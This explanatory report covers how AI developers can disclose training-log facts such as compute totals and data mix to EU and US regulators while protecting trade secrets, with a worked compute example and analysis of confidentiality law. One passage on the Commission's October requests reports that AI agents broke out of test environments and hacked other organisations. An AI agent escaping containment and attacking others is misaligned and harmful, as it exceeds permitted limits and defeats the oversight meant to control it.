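# Selective disclosure of AI training records to regulators under confidentiality duties

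## What developers must show and what they want to keep secret

In AI regulation, selective disclosure means showing a regulator only the part of a training record needed to support a claim, or only the fact that the record supports, and withholding the rest. This matters because governments have begun to attach legal duties to how developers make their models. A developer may have to show that training used less than a set amount of computation, or that the training data excluded a certain collection of books. The evidence is in the developer's own files, alongside information that competitors would like to have.

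Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. A large run repeats this step many times on thousands of chips over weeks or months.

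### The training log and the claims it supports

A provenance record is a record, made during training, of the data, code, hardware, computation and time used to produce a model. The training log is the ordered collection of these records for one run. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that developers give an auditor a similar log, which they called a "training transcript". It contains the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers already save at intervals.

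Regulators want three kinds of claim from such a log. The first is that the total training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is below a threshold. The second is that a named dataset was or was not in the training data. The third is about proportions, for example that at most a fifth of the tokens came from code repositories, or that at least a tenth came from licensed books.

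These claims differ in how much of the log they need. One genuine record of a training step that drew on a dataset is enough to show that the developer used it. Showing that the developer did not use it takes every record, since any missing one could contain the dataset. A compute total also needs every record, because each omission lowers it. A share needs a complete count of the tokens and an accurate label on each source. Choi and colleagues name two corresponding ways to cheat. In a "data addition" attack, the developer reports one dataset and secretly trains on more, which would make a claim to be under a threshold or to have left a dataset out false. In a "data subtraction" attack, it trains on less than it reports, and so could take credit for safety data it never used.

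Regulators mostly cannot check training data by testing the finished model instead of examining the log. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and that the same passage often appears in several sources, so its presence does not identify the dataset it came from. They rank disclosures by depth, starting with written descriptions, summary statistics and lists of sources, followed by queries that return yes or no for a given document, then access to part of the data, and finally access to all of it. Even with samples, a verifier can more easily confirm that the developer used the disclosed data than that it disclosed all the data it used.

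### Compute thresholds and the developer's own word

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, beginning with notifying the European Commission. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois use the same figure.

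Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that these thresholds have no strong technical basis. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation, and they can derive a small, capable model from a large one with a fraction of the computation. This is a fair objection to using compute as a measure of danger, but regulators still need to check developers' compute claims while the thresholds stand. The Commission can amend the European threshold, which is a reason to keep the full log, because a certificate that a model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would be of little use if the threshold were lowered.

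For now, both thresholds depend on the developer's own report. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A developer that believes it is under the threshold sends no notice, so it ordinarily makes no explicit claim to be under it. The transparency report that SB 53 requires with each new frontier model covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not computation. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that there was not yet any technical way to check a trainer's claims about the data, procedure or computation of a run.

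Pressure to check developers' claims is growing nonetheless. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In the United States, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that outside audits are optional in California but compulsory in Illinois. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's design as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. The verification part is less finished. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, an executive order of September 2026 directed state agencies to recommend approaches to mandatory independent verification and embedded auditors,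 and on 18 November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

### How to count the computation

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short rule gives the compute total:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP, because the program must calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the signals passing between the network's layers.

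The European Commission (2025) accepts this rule in its guidelines on the scope of the AI Act. For example, it estimates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The guidelines also allow developers to estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The two methods use different records, so a verifier with access to both can check one against the other.

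Neither formula specifies which computation to count. The Commission wants developers to include the computation used to generate privately held synthetic data, even for samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. The total excludes evaluations, exploratory research and the training of a larger parent model from which the developer distils a smaller one. A developer could therefore lower its total by labelling part of a training run as research, and the sum of the remaining records would still look correct.

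### A running example

Suppose a developer trains a dense model of 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, in a single run with no later fine-tuning and no synthetic data. The rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the European threshold and far under the Californian one. The developer keeps one provenance record for each of the 2^20 training steps. We chose a power of two to suit the hash trees (Merkle trees) used to commit to long lists of records.

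| Quantity | Value | What the developer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 100 billion | to hide it |
| Training tokens, D | 13 trillion | to hide it |
| Data mix | shares of web text, code, books and so on | to hide it |
| Compute total, C | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | to show that it is under 10^25 |
| Records in the log | 2^20 = 1,048,576 | to show that none is missing |
| Tokens per record | about 12.4 million | to hide it |
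| FLOP per record | about 7.4 × 10^18 | to hide it where possible |

The model is 22% below the threshold. The Commission lets providers report an estimate that is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30%, and 30% above 7.8 × 10^24 is 1.01 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Even an honest estimate that meets this standard would therefore not settle whether the model is below the threshold. The log is more useful for this. The developer would have had to run about 296,000 more steps to reach the threshold, so a verifier who could establish that no such steps exist would know that the model is below it.

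The records reveal much more than that answer. If the developer opens a single record in full, a reader can divide its FLOP by six times its tokens to get N, then multiply its tokens by the number of records to get D. From one record out of a million, the reader has learned two of the three things the developer meant to hide, and the sources listed in it give a small sample of the third, the data mix.

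### Trade secrets and the people they are kept from

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The data mix in the example would qualify if knowing it would save a rival costly experiments and the developer lets only a few employees see it. It would stop being a secret if the developer published it. SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents as needed to protect its trade secrets, provided that it describes the character of the redactions and the reason for them, as far as protecting the secrets allows, and keeps the full text for five years.

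Choi and colleagues propose tests for verifying a training run that add as little as 1.3% to the run's computation. However, the verifier receives the training data and the model's parameters, and Choi and colleagues assume that it will keep them safe. Whether a developer can accept that depends on whom it wants to keep this information from.

The regulator's staff and any experts it appoints have the most direct access to the file. They may be careless with it or later take a job with a competitor. SB 53 addresses this risk by limiting access to reports on the internal use of frontier models to personnel with a specific need to know.

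A company may be willing to let a safety office read a document but much less willing to let a tax authority, a prosecutor or an intelligence service have it. SB 53 allows the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to pass on reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers.

Members of the public can request government documents under public records laws, and journalists and litigants regularly do. California exempted incident reports, assessments of risks from internal model use, and whistleblower reports from its Public Records Act. A training log is none of these, so a developer that submitted one voluntarily could not assume it would be exempt.

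Competitors usually have to get the information indirectly, through a leak, a records request, a former official, or one of the regulator's routine publications. The Commission, for instance, must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while respecting trade secrets. Rivals can already infer from this list that a listed model's total compute probably passed 10^25 FLOP, and they can infer more from more exact figures.

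### Fixing a record without showing it

Much of what follows depends on a developer being able to commit to a record now and decide later who sees it. The basic tool is a hash, a short value that a public formula calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find another file with the same hash. With SHA-256, a widely used formula, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

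A hash alone does not hide a value that is easy to guess. If a record holds only the share of code in the data mix, as a whole percentage, there are 101 possible values, and a competitor could hash each one to see which matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random string, to the record before hashing it. The competitor would then have to guess the salt too, which is infeasible if it has 256 random bits.

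A salted hash can serve as a commitment, a short value that fixes a record without revealing it, so that nobody can change the record later. The developer in the running example might publish the hash of "D = 13 trillion" and a salt on the first day of training. If a dispute arises, the developer gives the verifier the statement and the salt, and the verifier recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues build their scheme on a commitment of this general type. The trainer publishes it before the run begins, and it covers the model's architecture, dataset and starting parameters.

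The same researchers acknowledge that commitments stop a developer from changing its records later but don't show that the records were true to begin with. A dishonest developer could invent a consistent set of records for a training run that never happened, or commit to most of a real run and leave the rest unrecorded. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would therefore add an independent device that observes the traffic between the machines during training.

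### Five answers, and where their supporters part

A developer can file its records with a regulator whose staff are legally bound to secrecy. It can also leave them with an accredited auditor, or with an escrow agent that releases them only on agreed conditions. It can keep the records on its own machines and let the regulator run queries on them, with only checked answers released. It can prove facts about the records cryptographically, using either hash trees, which let it reveal single records or totals, or zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the hidden data except that a statement about it is true. It can also publish part of the evidence, such as a summary of the data or a dated commitment, so that outsiders can check its later claims against it.

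People who favour one of these over another tend to disagree about three questions. The first is what competitors could learn from the disclosed figures. If disclosing a compute total is harmless, an elaborate proof that hides it is a waste of money. The second is who chooses the records that the verifier sees, since a developer that picks them can mislead with a truthful selection. The third is how far a developer can trust a regulator to keep what it receives secret despite attempted theft, requests from other parts of government and changes in the law.

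## Filing records with the European Commission under a duty of secrecy

In the most direct arrangement, the developer gives its records to a regulator, and the law forbids the regulator to pass them on. In the European Union, that regulator is the Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models for all 27 member states. The case for this arrangement is strong because officials who hold the records can ask follow-up questions about an odd figure, whereas a certificate or a cryptographic proof covers only the question someone chose beforehand. If the threshold changes, officials can apply the new one to the same records. EU law forbids them to reveal what they read and lets the Commission fine a developer that misleads them.

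The officials can also compare developers, which an auditor with a single client cannot do. Suppose the developer in the running example reports 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP on chips that each achieved 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is about 5.4 million chip-hours, which would use about 7.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. If the developer reported using 12 gigawatt-hours, the officials would ask what the other 4.4 were used for, and they could check other developers' files to see whether 1.4 kilowatts was normal. A developer that left the same training steps out of every figure would still pass, so these checks mainly catch careless fraud.

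### From the developer's files to a fine

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider (the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the EU market) must write technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and keep it up to date. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities only when they ask for it. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the number of parameters, the type and provenance of the training data, the number of data points, the FLOP used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. For the running example, the documentation would contain N, D and C, so an official could check that C is about 6ND.

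The duty applies both above and below the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission can ask a developer that says it is below the threshold for its figures. The one gap is that Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence with public parameters, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of exempt models need not keep the document that would show they were entitled to the exemption.

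Annex XI calls for totals and descriptions of a training run, not a record of each step. The million-record log in the running example would therefore normally stay with the developer until the Commission had a reason to ask for it.

Most of the large providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that they may use to show compliance. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which gathers the Article 53 documentation into one template and marks each item as meant for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. Under the Form, the AI Office must give the legal basis and purpose of any request and ask only for items strictly necessary for its task at the time, so a request about compute should not extend to the sections on data. National authorities have to go through the AI Office.

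The Commission can demand more than the Form covers. Article 91 lets it request the documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, and it would probably have to rely on the second power to obtain a training log. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for supplying incorrect information. A provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains fully responsible for its accuracy.

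The European Commission usually begins with technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office and a provider discuss the provider's practices. It calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they fall short.

A request can also start with the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that supports the AI Office. Under the 2025 rules on the panel, one member must draft the request and at least a third of the panel must support it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the panel members working on that task may see them, and each must first declare how they will keep the data confidential.

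The AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92 when the answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can then demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 provides for access to the "model", and it is debatable whether that covers the developer's training records, so Article 91 is the safer basis for a claim about compute or data.

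Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, refuses access, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, as well as one that breaches the Act's other rules. No such fine applies to a figure in a company's blog post. A developer that sends the Commission a log with 300,000 steps missing would risk a fine even before anyone had worked out whether the missing steps took it over the threshold.

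### The powers in use

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems but did not delay these powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the documentation for older models may not yet exist.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler did not consider them simple. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked how developers stop people or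 AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law, choosing those that had not published the compulsory summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request to a company that does not reply, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

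In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

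None of these accounts mentions a request for a compute total or a training log. The copyright questions come closest, since they concern what went into the models. In an open letter, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, such as those about compute use. The Commission has the power to obtain the records, but there is no public sign that it has used it to check this kind of claim.

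The October requests also showed that it is unclear how far the power reaches. The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Stanciuc notes that legal experts questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. A developer could raise a similar objection to a request for the records of its experimental runs. A verifier would need those records if it suspected the developer of labelling part of a training run as research.

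### What the duty of secrecy covers

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code, that they obtain through their work. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which covers journalists exercising freedom of expression and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. An official who found evidence of a crime in a training log might be able to rely on this exception.

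The same article allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and exercise their powers, which makes the promise in the Model Documentation Form legally binding. Authorities must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

That last duty has no fixed date, and the Commission could justify a long wait. The procedural rules it adopted in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, give it five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, and court proceedings can extend it further. A data mix might lose its commercial value well before then, but the developer could not count on early deletion to protect it.

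Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also binds individuals. Members of EU institutions and committees, officials and other staff must not disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, even after they leave. This partly addresses the worry about an official who later joins a competitor, although the article does not prohibit taking the job.

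Records filed under a duty of secrecy can still be shared with other authorities. Article 78 does not affect the exchange of information and warnings between authorities, or duties to provide information under the criminal law of member states. It also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. None of these provisions requires anyone to consult the developer first. A company willing to show its log to the AI Office but not to a foreign government has to rely on the Commission's judgement about where to send it.

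Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, a right of access to documents that the Commission holds, including documents it received from others. A competitor with a European subsidiary can therefore apply. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. When it is not obvious whether a document can be released, the Commission normally consults the company that supplied it. For competition cases, the Court of Justice accepted in *Commission v EnBW* (2014) a general presumption that the whole investigation file is exempt. The Commission would have good reason to argue for the same presumption in AI Act cases, but the Act does not provide for one.

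### Access with the developer's logging switched off

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, fills in what happens when the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92. The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. Article 2 lists the possible levels of access:

- use of the model through a programming interface
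- internal access
- access to source code
- access to the model's weights, meaning its parameters
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it

The Commission may demand access to everything the provider's own employees can access, and the provider may not add constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The level of access must suit the evaluation's objectives, so a question about total compute would hardly justify demanding a copy of the weights.

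Article 2 also allows the Commission to make the provider disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is reasonable, because a provider that could read the Commission's test questions could adjust the model to pass them, or learn what the investigators suspected. But security teams rely on access logs to find out who copied what. If the provider's weights or source code later appeared elsewhere, the provider would have no record of its own showing what the evaluators had opened. A
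replacement log, kept by the Commission and shared afterwards, would have met both concerns, but the regulation does not require one.

### Outside experts and a rival's lawyers

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure or directly from the scientific panel. Article 3 of the regulation requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, commit to confidentiality under Article 78 and comply with Article 339 of the Treaty. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have, or have access to, adequate security protocols.

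The developer cannot veto an expert. It may submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission may also end the appointment if the expert fails to protect secrets. Experts must stay independent throughout their appointment, but the regulation sets no waiting period before they can work for a competitor.

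Less obviously, a provider facing a fine may also see records that other companies filed. If the Commission intends to fine a provider, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. Article 8 then allows the provider to see the Commission's file, because it has a right to defend itself, and that file may include other companies' documents. For example, if the Commission used the energy figures from the running example to show that a rival's were implausible, those figures would become part of the case against the rival. This risk arises from the same comparison between developers that makes direct filing attractive.

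The regulation handles this by giving the rival less access than its advisers. The rival receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whose names the Commission knows in advance, may read the whole file unredacted. They may not pass the contents to anyone who has not signed the terms of disclosure, or use them for another purpose. The Commission can confine some documents to its premises. In exceptional circumstances it can withhold a document even from the advisers, if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance for the defence.

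If one of these advisers takes a job with the rival, or with another company in the same markets, during the investigation or the three years after it, both the adviser and the rival must inform the Commission. The adviser must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents. These rules are stricter than those for the Commission's own experts, but an adviser may still remember figures from the documents. A data mix fits on one page, and a technical expert who has read it may find it hard not to use it.

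### Marking a secret in time

In these proceedings, Article 9 of the regulation allows the Commission to require a developer to identify each document, or part of a document, that contains business secrets. The Commission may also set a deadline for the developer to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction without revealing the secret. If the developer fails to do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

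Nobody could write a separate justification for each record in a log of 2^20 records, so the developer would have to agree on classes of fields with the Commission. In choosing them, it would have to consider whether readers could estimate redacted values from the published ones. Suppose the redacted version shows the compute total of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, omits the parameter count N, and replaces the token count D with a range of 10 to 20 trillion. Even if both redactions are correct, a reader can divide the total by six times each end of the range and learn that the model has between 65 and 130 billion parameters.

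The Commission may also disagree that information is secret, or decide that an overriding interest requires disclosure. It must then tell the developer, which has one week to object. If the developer objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision that sets a date for disclosure, at least one week after it notifies the developer of the decision. The process could therefore take little more than two weeks, in which the developer would have to find its experts, write its objection and perhaps ask a court for an urgent order. The developer can request more time under Article 13, but the Commission decides whether to grant it.

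Voluntary filing slightly weakens the developer's position. Article 9 treats anyone who supplied documents voluntarily as having agreed that the Commission may give access to them under Article 8. Article 9's protections cover documents obtained for proceedings that the Commission has formally opened. Anything a developer sends before proceedings open, as all the companies contacted since August have done so far, falls under the more general rules of Article 78 and the Treaty.

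### Discretion, and remedies after a leak

The Commission decides in the first instance what is strictly necessary, when it no longer needs a file, which experts can safely see the records, and whether a rival's need to defend itself outweighs the protection of a secret. The Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, as Recital 169 confirms, but a lawsuit does not by itself suspend a decision. Unless a judge grants interim relief, the developer must hand over the records before the case is decided. It is also uncertain whether a developer could challenge a "simple" request in court, because in competition law only a request made by formal decision can be challenged directly.

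If records leak, Article 101 does not help the developer, because it provides for fines only on providers. The developer would have to claim damages from the EU under Article 340 of the Treaty, which requires it to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, actual damage and a causal link between them. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court held the Commission liable for failing to protect an informant against Hoffmann-La Roche, but halved the damages because the informant had also been careless. A claim over a training record would be harder, because the developer would need to put a monetary value on its lost lead in choosing data and show that the competitor learned the data mix from the Commission's copy, not from a former employee or the competitor's own experiments. The developer could also sue the competitor under national trade secrets law if the competitor knew or should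 have known that someone had disclosed the information unlawfully, but neither remedy would make the mix secret again.

A developer that files its log therefore has to trust the Commission to ask for no more than it needs, to guard the copies for possibly ten years or more, and to choose experts and partner authorities that will do the same. The developer has legal rights on each of these points but few ways to check the Commission's conduct. It can expect advance notice only of a deliberate decision to disclose something it has marked as secret.

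## Filing records with American authorities under trade secret and public records law

No American statute specifically protects the confidentiality of AI records given to regulators, as Article 78 of the AI Act does in Europe. If the developer in the running example sent its training log to a federal agency, the log's confidentiality would depend on general laws that also cover pesticide test data and supermarket sales figures. One law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets, another lets agencies refuse public requests for them, and the Constitution sometimes entitles the owner to compensation if the government publishes them. State agencies have their own public records laws. The protection therefore depends on which authority holds the record and what that authority promised when it received it.

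### Criminal penalties for officials

The Trade Secrets Act (*Disclosure of confidential information generally*, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, 2021) forbids federal officers and employees from disclosing trade secrets they learn through their work "to any extent not authorized by law". It also covers a company's processes, operations and confidential statistics, so the data mix and token count would probably qualify even if a court doubted they were trade secrets. An official who violates the Act faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be dismissed.

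The Act has gaps. It applies to a person "being" an officer or employee, which suggests that it does not cover former officials, whereas the duty on EU staff continues after they leave. A former official who sold the data mix might still be guilty of stealing a trade secret under another federal law. The Act does not bind state officials, and it mentions private-sector workers only if they are on a formal assignment to an agency, so it might not cover an outside consultant.

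Prosecutors must also prove that the official knew the information was confidential, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, a page of the Justice Department's archived manual. The manual advises against using the Act to prosecute officials who released information in a good-faith effort to comply with public records law. By August, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, showed two prosecutions under the Act in fiscal year 2026. The number may be low because officials rarely leak or because prosecutors rarely charge those who do.

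A developer cannot sue an official under the Trade Secrets Act. But in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Act applies to an agency's formal decisions as well as to leaks, and that a company can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing records in violation of the Act.

### Public requests and Exemption 4

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a competitor, can request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the federal government.

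For more than forty years, most courts that considered the question held that a company's information was confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. That changed after a South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked the Department of Agriculture for the food-stamp sales of every participating shop. Witnesses testified that rivals would use the figures to choose sites for new shops. The trial judge accepted that this could do some harm, but not that it would be substantial, and ordered the department to release the figures.

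In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the Freedom of Information Act does not mention competitive harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

This helps AI developers a great deal. Under the old test, the developer in the running example would have had to show how much a rival could gain from learning what share of the developer's training data is code. Now it mainly has to show that it keeps the figure private. If it published its compute total of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a blog post, it would lose this protection for that total.

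The Supreme Court did not decide whether an assurance of confidentiality is essential. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* tells agencies that an assurance can be implied, for example by a long practice of protecting similar records. If the agency did not indicate whether it would publish the information, the Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide* still treats privately held information as confidential. If the agency indicated that it would publish the information, Exemption 4 normally does not apply. Courts need not follow this guidance.

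A 2016 amendment may also have restored some need to show harm. It allows an agency to withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. The newspaper's request was too old for the amendment to apply.

FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. That requirement comes mostly from the Trade Secrets Act, which an official would violate by releasing the record without other legal authority. Neither the exemptions nor the Act keeps a developer's records from Congress, since FOIA expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress.

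### Notice before release

President Reagan's Executive Order 12600 (Reagan Library, 1987) required agencies to notify companies before releasing their confidential commercial information under FOIA. The order creates no right that a company can enforce in court, but it required agencies to write this notice procedure into their regulations.

The Commerce Department's version, *Confidential commercial information* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives the company seven working days to object, or ten if it asks for more time. A company that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the department rejects the objection, it must explain why and wait at least seven working days before releasing the information. The company can use that time to go to court.

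A developer should mark the sensitive parts of its log when it files the log, because a good-faith marking normally entitles it to notice if someone requests those parts under FOIA. The marking expires after ten years unless the developer justifies a longer period. A developer's objection to release may itself be open to a FOIA request, so the developer has to explain why a number is secret without revealing it. These rules concern public requests and do not require an agency to warn the developer before passing the log to another part of government.

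### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to disclose much of this kind of data and to use it when assessing competitors' products. Monsanto argued that these changes took its property.

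The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it filed each set of data. The answer depended on the date.

| When Monsanto filed the data | What the law then provided | Was later disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Pesticide law did not address disclosure of the data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency could not disclose trade secrets that the company had marked | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation |
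| From 1 October 1978 | The agency could disclose much of the data | No |

Between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto submitted its trade secrets under an explicit statutory guarantee of confidentiality. A trade secret is valuable because others can't use it, so disclosure in breach of that guarantee would destroy the property. After 1978, Monsanto knew the new terms and still filed because it wanted to sell pesticides.

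Before 1972, Monsanto's data was protected only by the Trade Secrets Act, which the Court described as "not a guarantee of confidentiality". The Act punishes only unauthorised disclosure, and Congress can always authorise more disclosure. The Court reasoned that Monsanto should have foreseen this possibility because its industry had long attracted public concern and regulation. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point and would have treated public disclosure of the pre-1972 data as a taking too.

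A developer that filed its training log with a federal agency today, without a specific promise of secrecy, would be in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972. If Congress later required agencies to publish every compute total they held, the developer would probably have no claim to compensation. Until the law changed, though, the agency's silence about confidentiality would be enough, in the Justice Department's view, to keep a competitor from getting the log through FOIA.

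Even an explicit promise of confidentiality would not let the developer stop publication. The Court refused to block the pesticide law because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. A developer that sued for compensation would have to persuade a court to put a price on its data mix. xAI has also made a property argument in *xAI v. Bonta*, its challenge to AB 2013, the California law that requires public summaries of training data.

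### What the AI rules add

The federal reporting duty of 2023 came closer to covering training records than either of the main state laws does. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require companies that trained, or planned to train, models using more than 10^26 operations to report their training activities, ownership of the model weights, security measures and safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials to publish information collected under its investigative powers if the company asks for confidentiality, unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

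California's SB 53 exempts two kinds of filings about risk from the state's public records law. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that they must be mindful of trade secrets.

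A developer may redact trade secrets only from the documents it publishes. It must keep the full text, which an investigator could compare with the public version. None of these documents has to include the training log. If a developer filed the log voluntarily, it could invoke California's general trade secret privilege, but a court can reject the privilege if it would conceal fraud or cause injustice.

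The governor signed the current text of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the Act's effective date. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same redaction rules as SB 53 and exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risk from the state's public records law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may share these documents with other government bodies and "may consider" the risk to trade secrets when it does, which is weaker than California's instruction. New York also cannot exempt a copy held by a federal agency from FOIA.

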